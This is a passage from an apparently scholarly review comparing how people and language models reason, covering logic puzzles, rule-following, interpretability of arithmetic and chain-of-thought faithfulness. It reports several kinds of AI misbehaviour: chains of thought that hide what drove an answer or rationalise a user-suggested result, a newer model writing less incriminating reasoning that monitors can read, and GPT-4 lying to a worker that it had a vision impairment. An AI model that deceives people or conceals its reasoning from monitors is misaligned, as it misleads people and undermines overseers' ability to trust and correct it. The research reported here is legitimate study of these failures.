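But Abe and colleagues' conclusion that models make matching errors doesn't hold well for the best models they tested. The three other reasoning models always picked the second-half card correctly on the "must" rules. On the arbitrary rules, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B mostly went wrong by turning over a card they didn't need. They did this more often when the card did not match the wording, which is the reverse of matching bias. Some of these mistakes might come from reading "if" as "if and only if", since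 any of the four cards could then break the rule.

### Right answers and the routes to them

The card puzzle shows that a reasoner can be right for a bad reason. Mondorf and Plank looked for this directly in older models. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, used 12 problems about coloured marbles in a box, from a 2002 study in which Van der Henst and colleagues had people think aloud. In one of them, the premises are:

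- There is either a white marble or a black one, but not both.
- There is either a black marble or a pink one, but not both.
- There is a pink marble if and only if there is a grey one.

The premises imply that if there is a white marble in the box, there is a grey one, and people reached this conclusion in several ways. Some supposed that there was a white marble and inferred that there was no black one, so there was a pink one, and therefore a grey one. Others built a chain of conditionals, from "if white, then not black" to "if pink, then grey", and concluded "if white, then grey". Others combined two premises into a new statement, then combined that with the next premise. The most common method was to draw a diagram of the two possibilities, which are that the box has white, pink and grey marbles or that it has only a black one.

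Mondorf and Plank had two annotators label 300 written answers from five small open models. The table compares how often people and two of the models used each strategy, as a share of all the strategies each of them used:

| Strategy | People | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| diagram of possibilities | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| chain of conditionals | 25% | 47% | 11% |
| supposition | 21% | 42% | 38% |
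| combining premises | 19% | 3% | 38% |
| formal symbols or truth tables | 0% | 6% | 9% |

The two models differ from each other about as much as either differs from people. The models' lack of diagrams probably matters little, since they could only write text, while people had pen and paper. The formal symbols are a more interesting difference, because no one in the 2002 study used them, though people trained in logic can.

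In these written answers, the models used the same kinds of reasoning steps as people but weren't good at carrying them out. All the people reached the right conclusions, though their reasoning wasn't always sound. The models were right about half the time, which is what guessing would achieve, and the best of them reasoned soundly in only 32% of its answers. Models often reached the right conclusion through invalid reasoning, and occasionally reasoned soundly but then gave the wrong answer.

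Models made some familiar mistakes, such as dropping a "not" partway through a chain. They also sometimes went from "if A, then B" to "if not A, then not B", a fallacy that logicians call denying the antecedent and that people commit too. That step was reasonable in Mary's case, because she probably meant "only if", but it is an error in the marble problems, where the premises use "if and only if" wherever that is intended.

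### Why shared mistakes are better evidence

Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. If so, a model and a person making the same mistake is better evidence that they share a method than both getting the right answer.

Suppose two reasoners each get 90% of a set of questions right, and each question has one right answer and four wrong ones. If their methods are unrelated and their mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong answers, they will both be right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and give the same wrong answer 0.1 × 0.1 × ¼ = 0.25% of the time. If they use exactly the same method, they will both be right 90% of the time and give the same wrong answer 10% of the time. Using the same method therefore makes a shared wrong answer 40 times as likely, but a shared right answer only about 1.1 times as likely.

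Real experiments give weaker evidence than this. When the only choices are "valid" and "invalid", there is only one way to be wrong, and the ratio drops from 40 to 10. It drops further if some questions are hard whatever method is used. Lampinen and colleagues found that models tended to get the same syllogisms wrong as people did, even after accounting for whether belief helped or hindered. That is better evidence than similar average scores, but some of those syllogisms may have been confusingly worded.

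Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, compared in more detail how people and models learn rules. They used data from an experiment in which people had to work out the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy". Participants saw up to five shapes at a time, said which were wudsy, learned the right answers and moved on to the next set. The rule might be "blue or small, but not both", or something harder such as "the same colour as another object in the set". There were 112 rules, and each list of sets had about 75 objects. The models got the same task in words.

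On the simpler rules, which need only "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4 was right about 99% of the last quarter of the objects, compared with 93% for people. On rules that involve comparing objects, it scored 74% and people scored 79%. GPT-4's scores were close to people's, but it often stated its rules as long lists of cases. For "the only blue object", it offered "small blue (rectangle or triangle)", which fitted 82% of the examples it had seen. It never correctly stated any of the harder rules. People may sometimes do something similar, since those in the original experiment generally couldn't describe their rules precisely.

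Loo and colleagues then compared mistakes as well as successes by checking the probability a model gave to calling each object wudsy against the proportion of people who called it that. They trained one copy of Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, further on the correct answers and another on people's answers. On new lists of objects, the copy trained on correct answers was about 93% accurate, but its probabilities explained only 57.6% of the variation in people's answers. The copy trained on people's answers was less accurate, but its probabilities explained 84.8%. It also matched people's learning more closely than the best existing program with logical concepts built in, including the dips in accuracy when a new example contradicts the rule someone has been using.

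This supports the point about mistakes, since a model can be right nearly all the time and still miss much of the pattern in how people respond. The result is weaker evidence that ordinary models learn rules as people do, because the researchers had trained this copy to imitate people. Still, the copy hadn't just memorised people's responses, because it matched people about equally well on 20 rules that the researchers had left out of the training. But the extra training made almost no difference on a rule about which colour was in the majority, an idea that none of the training rules used. Gemma seems to have learned how people combine certain logical concepts, but it couldn't extend this to a concept missing from the training.

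### Whether models copy people's mistakes

Models may also make the same mistakes as people because they learned them from the enormous amount of human writing they were trained on. In that case, the shared mistakes wouldn't show that models reason as people do, just as two students' identical exam errors don't show that they think alike if one copied from the other.

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, trace models' human-like biases to three sources: training text that reflects people's errors, further training on the preferences of human raters (who have biases of their own), and the design of the network. A transformer that processes text in one direction can favour information because of its position, whatever data the model was trained on. People are sensitive to order too, but presumably for other reasons, so this would be a shared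 error that comes from neither copying nor a common method.

The simplest kind of copying is repeating an answer from the training text. That is unlikely to explain the belief bias that Lampinen and colleagues found, since they wrote new problems. It is a bigger worry for the card puzzle, which is so famous that a model could have learned about the typical mistake from a textbook. Models might instead pick up a general habit of reasoning badly from people who reason badly in writing. The habit would then be real, and a model would apply it to new arguments just as someone who learned a fallacy from their parents would. But sharing the habit wouldn't be independent evidence that the model and the person had arrived at the same method.

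A language model may develop belief bias even if its training text contains no bad reasoning. A system that learns to predict text will expect "Some dogs are canines" more than "Some dogs are cats", because the first fits what people write much better. If this expectation influences how it judges arguments, it will have a belief bias. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that content effects in people might also emerge from simple learning about the world. On that account, people and models would make the same mistake because neither can easily judge an argument separately from what they have learned. That would be a real similarity, though a much looser one than following the same steps.

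The best test would be to give a new task to a model not trained on people's answers and see whether it made the same detailed pattern of mistakes as people. The rule-learning task is unusual enough, but models without that training matched people much less well on it. The figure was 84.8% for the copy of Gemma trained on people's answers, but only about 42% for GPT-4 in an earlier study that Loo and colleagues cite.

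Evidence from shared mistakes is also getting harder to collect because better models make fewer mistakes. On the card puzzle, the strongest models' remaining mistakes ran in the opposite direction to people's. That suggests the models use a different procedure from people, but not a different rule, since the correct cards are the same for both.

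## Which procedure a model follows, and whether its written steps show it

Suppose someone has added many pairs of numbers, all of them below 57, and has always got the right answer. They now meet 68 + 57 for the first time and answer 125. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke imagined a sceptic who tells them that the answer should have been 5. According to the sceptic, they had always used "plus" to mean "quus", which works like this:

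- If x and y are both below 57, x quus y = x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y = 5.

Their past sums fit both functions, since 20 quus 30 is 50, just like 20 plus 30. Everyone agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, so the puzzle isn't about arithmetic. It is about what makes it true that this person meant plus. They might say that they were following the school method of adding columns and carrying. But they have carried only a finite number of times, so the sceptic can suggest a strange meaning for "carry" as well. (As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out, Kripke set out the argument as it had struck him in reading Wittgenstein, without endorsing it.)

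Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the puzzle to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. A model's training text is a finite history of use, like the person's past sums, and so is any test. A model that passes a test on new sums agrees with addition on those sums too, but infinitely many other functions also agree with addition on all the sums in the training text and the test.

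### Dispositions and correction

Kripke objected to the natural reply that someone means plus if they are disposed to answer with the sum, even for numbers they have never added. He argued that people's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry, this account seems to imply that they are correctly following some other rule, when we want to say they are adding badly.

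A model's dispositions are easier to test than a person's, because researchers can give it any number of sums without tiring it. Barman and colleagues report that models were nearly always right on numbers no longer than those in their training, but that their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Many of the remedies they examined increased the length models could handle, but none eliminated the collapse. On a simple dispositional account, these models meant something like quus by "+", with a cut-off where their training examples stopped.

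People fail at long sums too, but usually more gradually. Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learned the rule to decline gradually as well, for reasons such as limited memory, so they take a sudden collapse as a sign that it hasn't learned the rule. This inference seems reasonable for a network that has to produce the sum by itself. It is weaker for a model that can run a calculator program, just as an accountant's use of a spreadsheet doesn't make us doubt that she knows addition.

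Kripke's own answer is that no fact about a person in isolation makes it true that they meant plus, but a community can treat them as meaning plus if their answers mostly agree with its own and they respond to correction. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) describes this as a matter of public practice and shared standards of correction. By those standards, a model that outputs 5 for 68 + 57 has made a mistake, regardless of what happens inside it.

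Barman and colleagues argue that other people hold a speaker to a rule through an ongoing practice, while a model in a test faces only a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. That is true of a test, but users correct models every day and developers retrain them. Fenoglio's account of commitments raised the question of whether this makes the model answerable for its mistakes or only means that people keep adjusting it.

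*A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* combines the two answers. It gives up the idea that words have standards of correct use and explains meaning by agreement between speakers' dispositions. A person and a model would then mean the same by "plus" to the extent that they are disposed to give the same answers. This view is attractive because experiments can test it. But it would leave no difference between following the same rule and giving the same answers in a very wide range of cases, so we couldn't say that two bookkeepers with different totals were both bound by arithmetic. Non-reductionists, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* also discusses, keep standards of correct use by treating meaning as a fact that needs no explanation in other terms, but this offers little help in deciding whether a model means anything.

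### What a written rule leaves out

A model can't settle which procedure it follows just by stating its rule. Lewis Carroll showed why in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Carroll's example came from Euclid, but the same argument can be made about herons. The tortoise accepts that every heron is a wader and that every wader is a bird, but doesn't yet accept that every heron is a bird. Achilles tells him that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes this down as a third premise. The tortoise now accepts three premises and still hasn't drawn the conclusion. Achilles can add a fourth, which says that if the first three are true then the conclusion must be, but the tortoise can accept that too without drawing the conclusion, and so on forever.

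Carroll's dialogue suggests that a rule of inference has to be something the reasoner does with the premises, not just another premise. The opposite mistake is to assume that anyone whose behaviour fits a rule is following it. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024), an essay on neural networks, gives the example of someone who is quiet in a cemetery, who may be showing respect or may have a sore throat.

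Like the tortoise, a model can be given a rule and still fail to apply it. Barman and colleagues conclude that describing a rule explicitly isn't enough to make models extend it reliably, and neither are the other remedies they considered. The same point applies when a model writes its own chain of thought. The text may contain "Every heron is a wader", "Every wader is a bird" and "So every heron is a bird", but a computation inside the network produces the third sentence from the other two, and the text doesn't record that computation. Writing out more steps makes the gaps between them smaller but doesn't remove them.

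### How one model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied what happens in those gaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. A network's individual units are hard to interpret because each often takes part in many unrelated tasks. So the researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. For a given input, they traced which features influenced which others on the way to the output. They checked these traces by turning features up or down in the original model.

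When the input was "36+59=", they found two paths running in parallel:

- Rough size: features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- Last digit: features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. In this account, the two paths together give the right answer without carrying a 1, even though the rough estimate is off by three.

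The last-digit path works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, which most people also have. The model also uses it outside explicit arithmetic problems. For example, the path was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995, the year of the volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

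Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced the 95 in that same conversation, they found the same features as before. They say the model's account differs from its computation because it learned to explain addition from people's explanations, which usually mention carrying, but developed its circuits for adding through whatever parameter changes improved its predictions.

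This evidence comes from one model and one kind of sum. The researchers say their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the inputs they try, and even then captures only a small part of what the network does. They can't rule out steps that the features missed.

#### Looking for the carry

Other researchers have looked for a carry directly. In a test from *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a model adds 347 and 231, which gives 578 with no carrying. The researchers then replace the activations that handle the units digit with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. The answer should become 582 if these activations hold the carry as well as the digit, and 572 if they hold only the digit. The researchers took their results as further evidence that models use separate circuits for separate digit positions.

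These methods can easily appear to find a carry that the model doesn't represent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, seemed at first to locate one in the middle layers of a Llama model. Those activations probably represented the tens digit of the answer, because the carry always went together with that digit in the sums the benchmark used.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried to read and change the carries in Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Simple classifiers could recover the carries from the model's activations, but changing them was much harder. Dalton chose pairs of sums for which switching one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. In the fully trained model, one method produced the predicted answer for 12.5% of 64 pairs, and another never did. So the activations contain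 information about carries, but we have no good evidence that the model uses it the way a person does. The methods may also have targeted the wrong part of the model.

Neural networks can learn to carry when multiplying. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small model on multiplication, with spaces between the digits of the answer, and found an explicit representation of the carry. The paper suggests that large models lack such a representation because nothing in their training data required them to carry systematically.

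#### What the circuit settles

Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently didn't add 36 and 59 by the school method, so its procedure differed from the one it described. It may still have followed the same rule, just as a person using an abacus may. Reiland's *Rule‐Following II* describes rule-following as acting in a way that something general seems both to guide and to constrain normatively. Normative constraint means that the action can fail to meet a standard. Tracing a circuit can show what guides an answer, but not what standard the answer has to meet.

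Looking inside can still rule out some functions. A network that computed quus would need some way to detect numbers of 57 or more and switch its output to 5, and researchers could search for it. (They needn't bother with Kripke's own version here, since 36 quus 59 is 5 and the model answered 95. A version with a cut-off at a million would be harder to exclude.)

Even if researchers found such a switch, it could be a fault in a network that was supposed to add, or a working part of a network that was supposed to compute quus. Kripke made the same point about calculators. To say which of a calculator's outputs are malfunctions, we have to know what its designer meant it to do. Nobody designed the addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so if its outputs can be wrong, the standard must come from elsewhere, most plausibly from the people whose practice of adding it learned from and who now use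 its answers. The circuit is therefore strong evidence about which procedure the model follows, but it does little to settle which rule the model follows.

### How well people explain themselves

People also give wrong accounts of their own reasoning. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pair on the far right was chosen by 40% of them, and the pair on the far left by only 12%. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when the researchers asked.

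Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain a choice by giving a reason that commonly counts as a good one, whether or not it influenced the choice. Lindsey and colleagues give a similar explanation for the model's claim that it added by carrying. A wrong self-report therefore doesn't show that the model reasons in a way no person does.

The comparison is limited, though, because the shoppers were explaining why they preferred something, which is harder than listing the steps of a sum. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to while they work, and studies that ask people to think aloud depend on this. Someone who has just added 36 and 59 on paper and says "I carried the 1" is probably right, though they couldn't say how they knew that 6 + 9 is 15.

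### Whether a chain of thought states what drove the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum after it had given the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the answer can depend on it, so a chain of thought is more likely to be accurate than an explanation given afterward. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran something like the stockings experiment on models by adding misleading cues to the input, such as a pattern in where the right answers appeared in earlier examples, or a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that these cues swayed the models' answers but didn't appear in their chains of thought. Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed the chains themselves, by cutting them short or inserting mistakes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful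 Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer. This suggests that they didn't always need the steps they had written.

Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a detailed chain of thought can still omit something that influenced the answer.

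Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions, using the same six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models mentioned 53.9% of the hints that appealed to a user's opinion and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency with earlier answers.

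These rates depend on how the cases are classified. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about a user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Using a keyword search, Young also found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers, and suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. The gap doesn't establish this, because final answers are shorter than chains of thought, and people also leave things out when they summarise.

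A model may also acknowledge some influences far more often than others. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles, and that the model mentioned 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Perhaps the model, like many people, mentions a misleading suggestion to argue against it but leaves out a good one because it treats the idea as one it would have had anyway.

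Planted hints are artificial, but chains of thought can be unfaithful without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in answers to ordinary questions. If a model answers "yes" to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" and argues differently each time, something other than its stated reasons probably determined the answers. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests but were not entirely faithful.

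Lindsey and colleagues found a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku's chain of thought didn't match the procedure it followed. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, by 5 as part of a calculation, and told it that the user had already got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4, as if it had calculated forwards. Its features showed that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the chain ended at that answer instead. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the features matched the written steps, and suggesting a wrong answer didn't change the result.

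Models sometimes rely on their chains of thought to reach an answer. Dalton blocked Olmo-3's attention to selected parts of its written working on addition problems and measured how much its later predictions changed. After a stage of training that rewarded correct answers, blocking statements about carries changed the predictions more than blocking randomly chosen statements. Earlier versions of the model also did better when they were given working written by the fully trained version. So a model that doesn't appear to carry when it answers immediately may still use a carry it has written down.

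Most of this evidence comes from models that newer ones have replaced, and a newer model's written reasoning isn't always more revealing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, which makes its written reasoning less informative to monitors.

Unfaithfulness matters a lot to anyone who wants to know why a model gave an answer. It matters less to someone judging whether the written argument is good, because they can check each step, sometimes with a computer program, without knowing what produced it. A mathematician may guess a theorem from a picture and then publish a proof that never mentions the picture, and this doesn't make the proof worse. The invented cosine is different because the reader can't tell that the step is unsupported without calculating the cosine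 themselves.

### Features that several languages share

If the written steps aren't the whole procedure, the rest might not take place in any particular language. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each case, features for "opposite" and "small" led to features for "large", while separate features tracked which language to answer in. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual here, 20 were active in all three versions.

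Researchers tested this by changing one part at a time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English text, the model produced a synonym in all three languages. When they replaced "small" with "hot", it produced a word for "cold" in each language.

To see how general this is, the researchers ran the model on paragraphs and their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The early and late layers, which deal with particular words, were much more specific to one language.

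English still works as a sort of default, because many of the shared features have stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages. But the step from "small" to "large" seems to be largely the same whichever language the user writes in. A model that writes out an argument in French and then in Chinese may therefore use much of the same procedure both times. This makes it less plausible that the model only imitates the typical wording of arguments in each language, though it doesn't show that the shared features match the concepts of French or Chinese speakers.

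### States a model can put into words

People can report the intermediate results they hold in mind but not how they recognise a face. Researchers at Anthropic found a similar division inside several Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's activations that the model can put into words.

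For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the network's final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They averaged this over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

A state might lead to a certain word in one text for some accidental reason, but averaging leaves the general tendency to produce that word. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, then scoring the result as the model normally scores possible next tokens, gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such derivatives. Each word corresponds to a direction in the activations, and the J-space consists of combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

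In one test, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", which was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers also gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers, the order in which a person would calculate them.

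The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in a model's activations, but it influences this kind of reasoning much more than that share suggests. On 90 two-step questions, the researchers took a fuller representation of the middle step and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, but only 6% when they stopped it from affecting the J-space later on.

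Many other tasks hardly depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

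Suppressing the J-space had a similar effect. The strongest suppression reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but the model could still judge whether a sentence was acceptable and extract answers from a passage. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold what the J-space would otherwise hold, much as a person uses paper to avoid keeping numbers in their head. This is further evidence that chains of thought can help produce a model's answer.

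The finding comes from a company studying its own models, but others have begun to examine it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache questioned the team while it was still revising the report, and added some of the later findings to their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it worked poorly for small numbers. Models may handle these outside the J-space, or the lens may represent them badly. So it isn't clear whether the paths that add 36 and 59 are among the processes a model can't report.

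If the division is real, a model's account of its reasoning should be more trustworthy for intermediate results like 21 and 42 than for automatic processes. But asking about a process can change what is in the J-space. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of similar length, and broke its own lines at about the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens as it wrote, and swapping numbers in the J-space didn't change where the lines ended. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model correctly answered 46, using a representation it hadn't needed for breaking the lines.

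## Whether a model keeps the same meaning and aim throughout an argument

A council wants to build a path beside a river, and Ann argues against it:

> Herons nest on the bank.
> Building work disturbs nesting birds.
> So building on the bank would disturb herons.

Her meaning, her commitments and her aim have to stay the same as she argues. If "bank" changes its meaning partway through, she is equivocating. If she later admits that the nests belong to ducks, she has to give up the conclusion, because it rested on a premise she no longer accepts. And if she set out to show whether the path would harm wildlife but ends by showing that it would cost too much, she hasn't answered the council's question, even if every step is valid.

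When terms keep the same meaning throughout an argument, its premises connect with each other. A reasoner who keeps the same commitments can rely on an earlier conclusion without proving it again. Keeping the same aim doesn't help make an argument valid, but it determines which of the many valid conclusions are worth drawing and when the argument is finished. Ann can still change her mind, as long as she says so and withdraws everything that depended on the claim she gave up.

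### What an intention would supply

Ann's intentions normally keep her meaning and aim the same throughout an argument. A communicative intention is a speaker's intention that an audience take the words in a particular way. Millière and Buckner describe such intentions as fairly determinate, stable over time and rationally integrated with the speaker's other intentions and beliefs. When Ann says "bank", she means the riverside and not the business, she still means it two sentences later, and this fits her belief that herons live near water. Communicative intentions are often nested. A philosophy professor giving a lecture intends to teach the students something and, as part of that, to explain an objection to utilitarianism.

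Millière and Buckner doubt that models have intentions like these. If a user tells a model to answer as a bird scientist, it tends to give accurate facts about birds, but if the user asks for a conspiracy theorist, it may claim that birds are robots. Its answer to the very same prompt can also change from one run to the next. They imagine a model ending a paragraph about a retiring chief executive with "She left the company in a strong position." Either the company or the executive could be in the strong position, and they doubt that there is any fact about which one the model meant. (If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that meaning needs intention, the problem goes well beyond ambiguous sentences.)

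Playing a part on request is poor evidence that a model lacks intentions, since the professor could play a conspiracy theorist too. Variation between runs is more relevant, because it suggests nothing settled the answer in advance.

Millière and Buckner allow that models may have something like intentions in a limited sense. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its private reasoning that it should make up an excuse, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. People had set the goal, but the deception was an intermediate step that the model carried over from its reasoning into its reply. This is one anecdote about a system that outsiders couldn't examine. Games in which a model has to choose something and stick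 to it give more systematic evidence.

### Choosing a word and keeping it

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the others try to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Murray Shanahan and colleagues observe in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a model can answer the questions without having settled on an object. At the end it names an object that fits its answers, but if the user regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits. A person who had been thinking of a piano would say "piano" both times. Shanahan and colleagues suggest picturing a set of possible objects that shrinks as each new answer rules some out.

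People can play like this too. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares the model with the "surprise" version described by the physicist John Wheeler. In that version, the answering players secretly agree not to choose an object and only make sure each answer fits the earlier ones. The person guessing can't tell from the answers that no object was chosen.

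A run of consistent answers is weak evidence that a player has committed to anything. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) had models pick a word from a list of 80 to 100 and answer up to 20 questions about it, and counted a game as lost only if one answer contradicted another. Gemini 2.0 Pro succeeded in 95.5% of games and the cheaper Flash-Lite in 82.5%, but either could have done this without choosing a word, as in Wheeler's version of the game, by keeping each answer consistent with the earlier ones.

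#### Asking about every number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, found a way to check whether a model has made a hidden choice. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret, then asked whether it was a particular number, such as 7. They asked about each number in 200 separate conversations.

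Suppose a model really chooses a number, picking 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the other 40%. If it answers honestly, it will say yes 60% of the time when asked about 7, 40% of the time when asked about 3, and never when asked about any other number. These rates add up to 100%, as they would whatever numbers it favoured. For 11 of the 17 models, the rates added up to less than 5%. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 answered no to every number from 1 to 10 in all 2,000 conversations. Huang and colleagues think the models were in effect estimating whether a guess would be right, and any single guess out of ten is probably wrong.

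Some totals were close to 100%. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 108.5% for ten numbers, but its total was 218% when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.5% when the range was 1 to 40, so the good result looks like a coincidence.

#### Hangman with and without notes

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model keeps a choice over several turns. The model hosted Hangman, in which the host picks a secret word and shows where each correctly guessed letter goes. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed word, and all fitted the letters shown. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest.

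They also tried a version for medical training, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and the user asks about symptoms. The table shows how often four open models passed, out of 50 runs each:

| Game and memory | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman, private notes | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
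| Illness, conversation only | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Illness, private notes | 70% | 96% | 18% | 56% |

The notes were a short text that the model rewrote every turn and the player never saw, with entries such as "Secret word: planet". They were usually under 100 tokens long. Letting the model decide for itself when to update them worked less well. Four existing memory products, which store and look up what people and models have said, hardly helped with Hangman, because nobody had said the word. (Qwen3 32B often gave the illness away, which may be why notes did so little for it there.)

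In the runs without notes, Baldelli and colleagues deleted the model's hidden chain of thought after every turn, as they report standard chat services do. When they played Hangman with Gemini 3 in November 2025, its reasoning summary showed it choosing "GALAXY". When asked whether the word contained an A, it reasoned about "JUNGLE" instead and said no. When the researchers let the open models keep all their hidden reasoning, the pass rates in Hangman rose to between 82% and 98%. These models can evidently use an earlier choice if the surrounding software preserves it.

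Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model whose replies depend only on the visible conversation can't keep a secret word. Suppose the letters shown so far fit both "planet" and "puppet", and the player guesses A. The right reply is yes if the word is "planet" and no if it is "puppet". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model's chance of replying yes must be the same, and it can't be right in both.

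The proof shows less than it seems to, because it assumes that the same conversation could go with either word. A model that always picked "planet" would need no memory, since it could arrive at "planet" afresh on every turn and the player couldn't tell the difference. The proof rules out only a secret that can vary while the visible conversation stays the same. The models in the experiment failed because they didn't arrive at the same word each time.

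#### Choices made afterwards

Huang and colleagues also adapted a magic trick. The performer tells you to think of four numbers, repeat them in the same order to make eight, and move some of them around. You then set one aside and discard the others until one is left, which always matches the one you set aside. Models had to do this silently and then name both numbers. No model answering without written reasoning got a match in more than 26% of trials. Among the models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 always got a match and o3-mini did so in 96.7% of trials.

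Those successes don't show that the models had been tracking four numbers since the start. A model that writes out its reasoning can invent four numbers at the final question and work through the moves then. A model that answered 7 to both questions would also pass without tracking anything, and more than two thirds of o4-mini's successes involved a 7.

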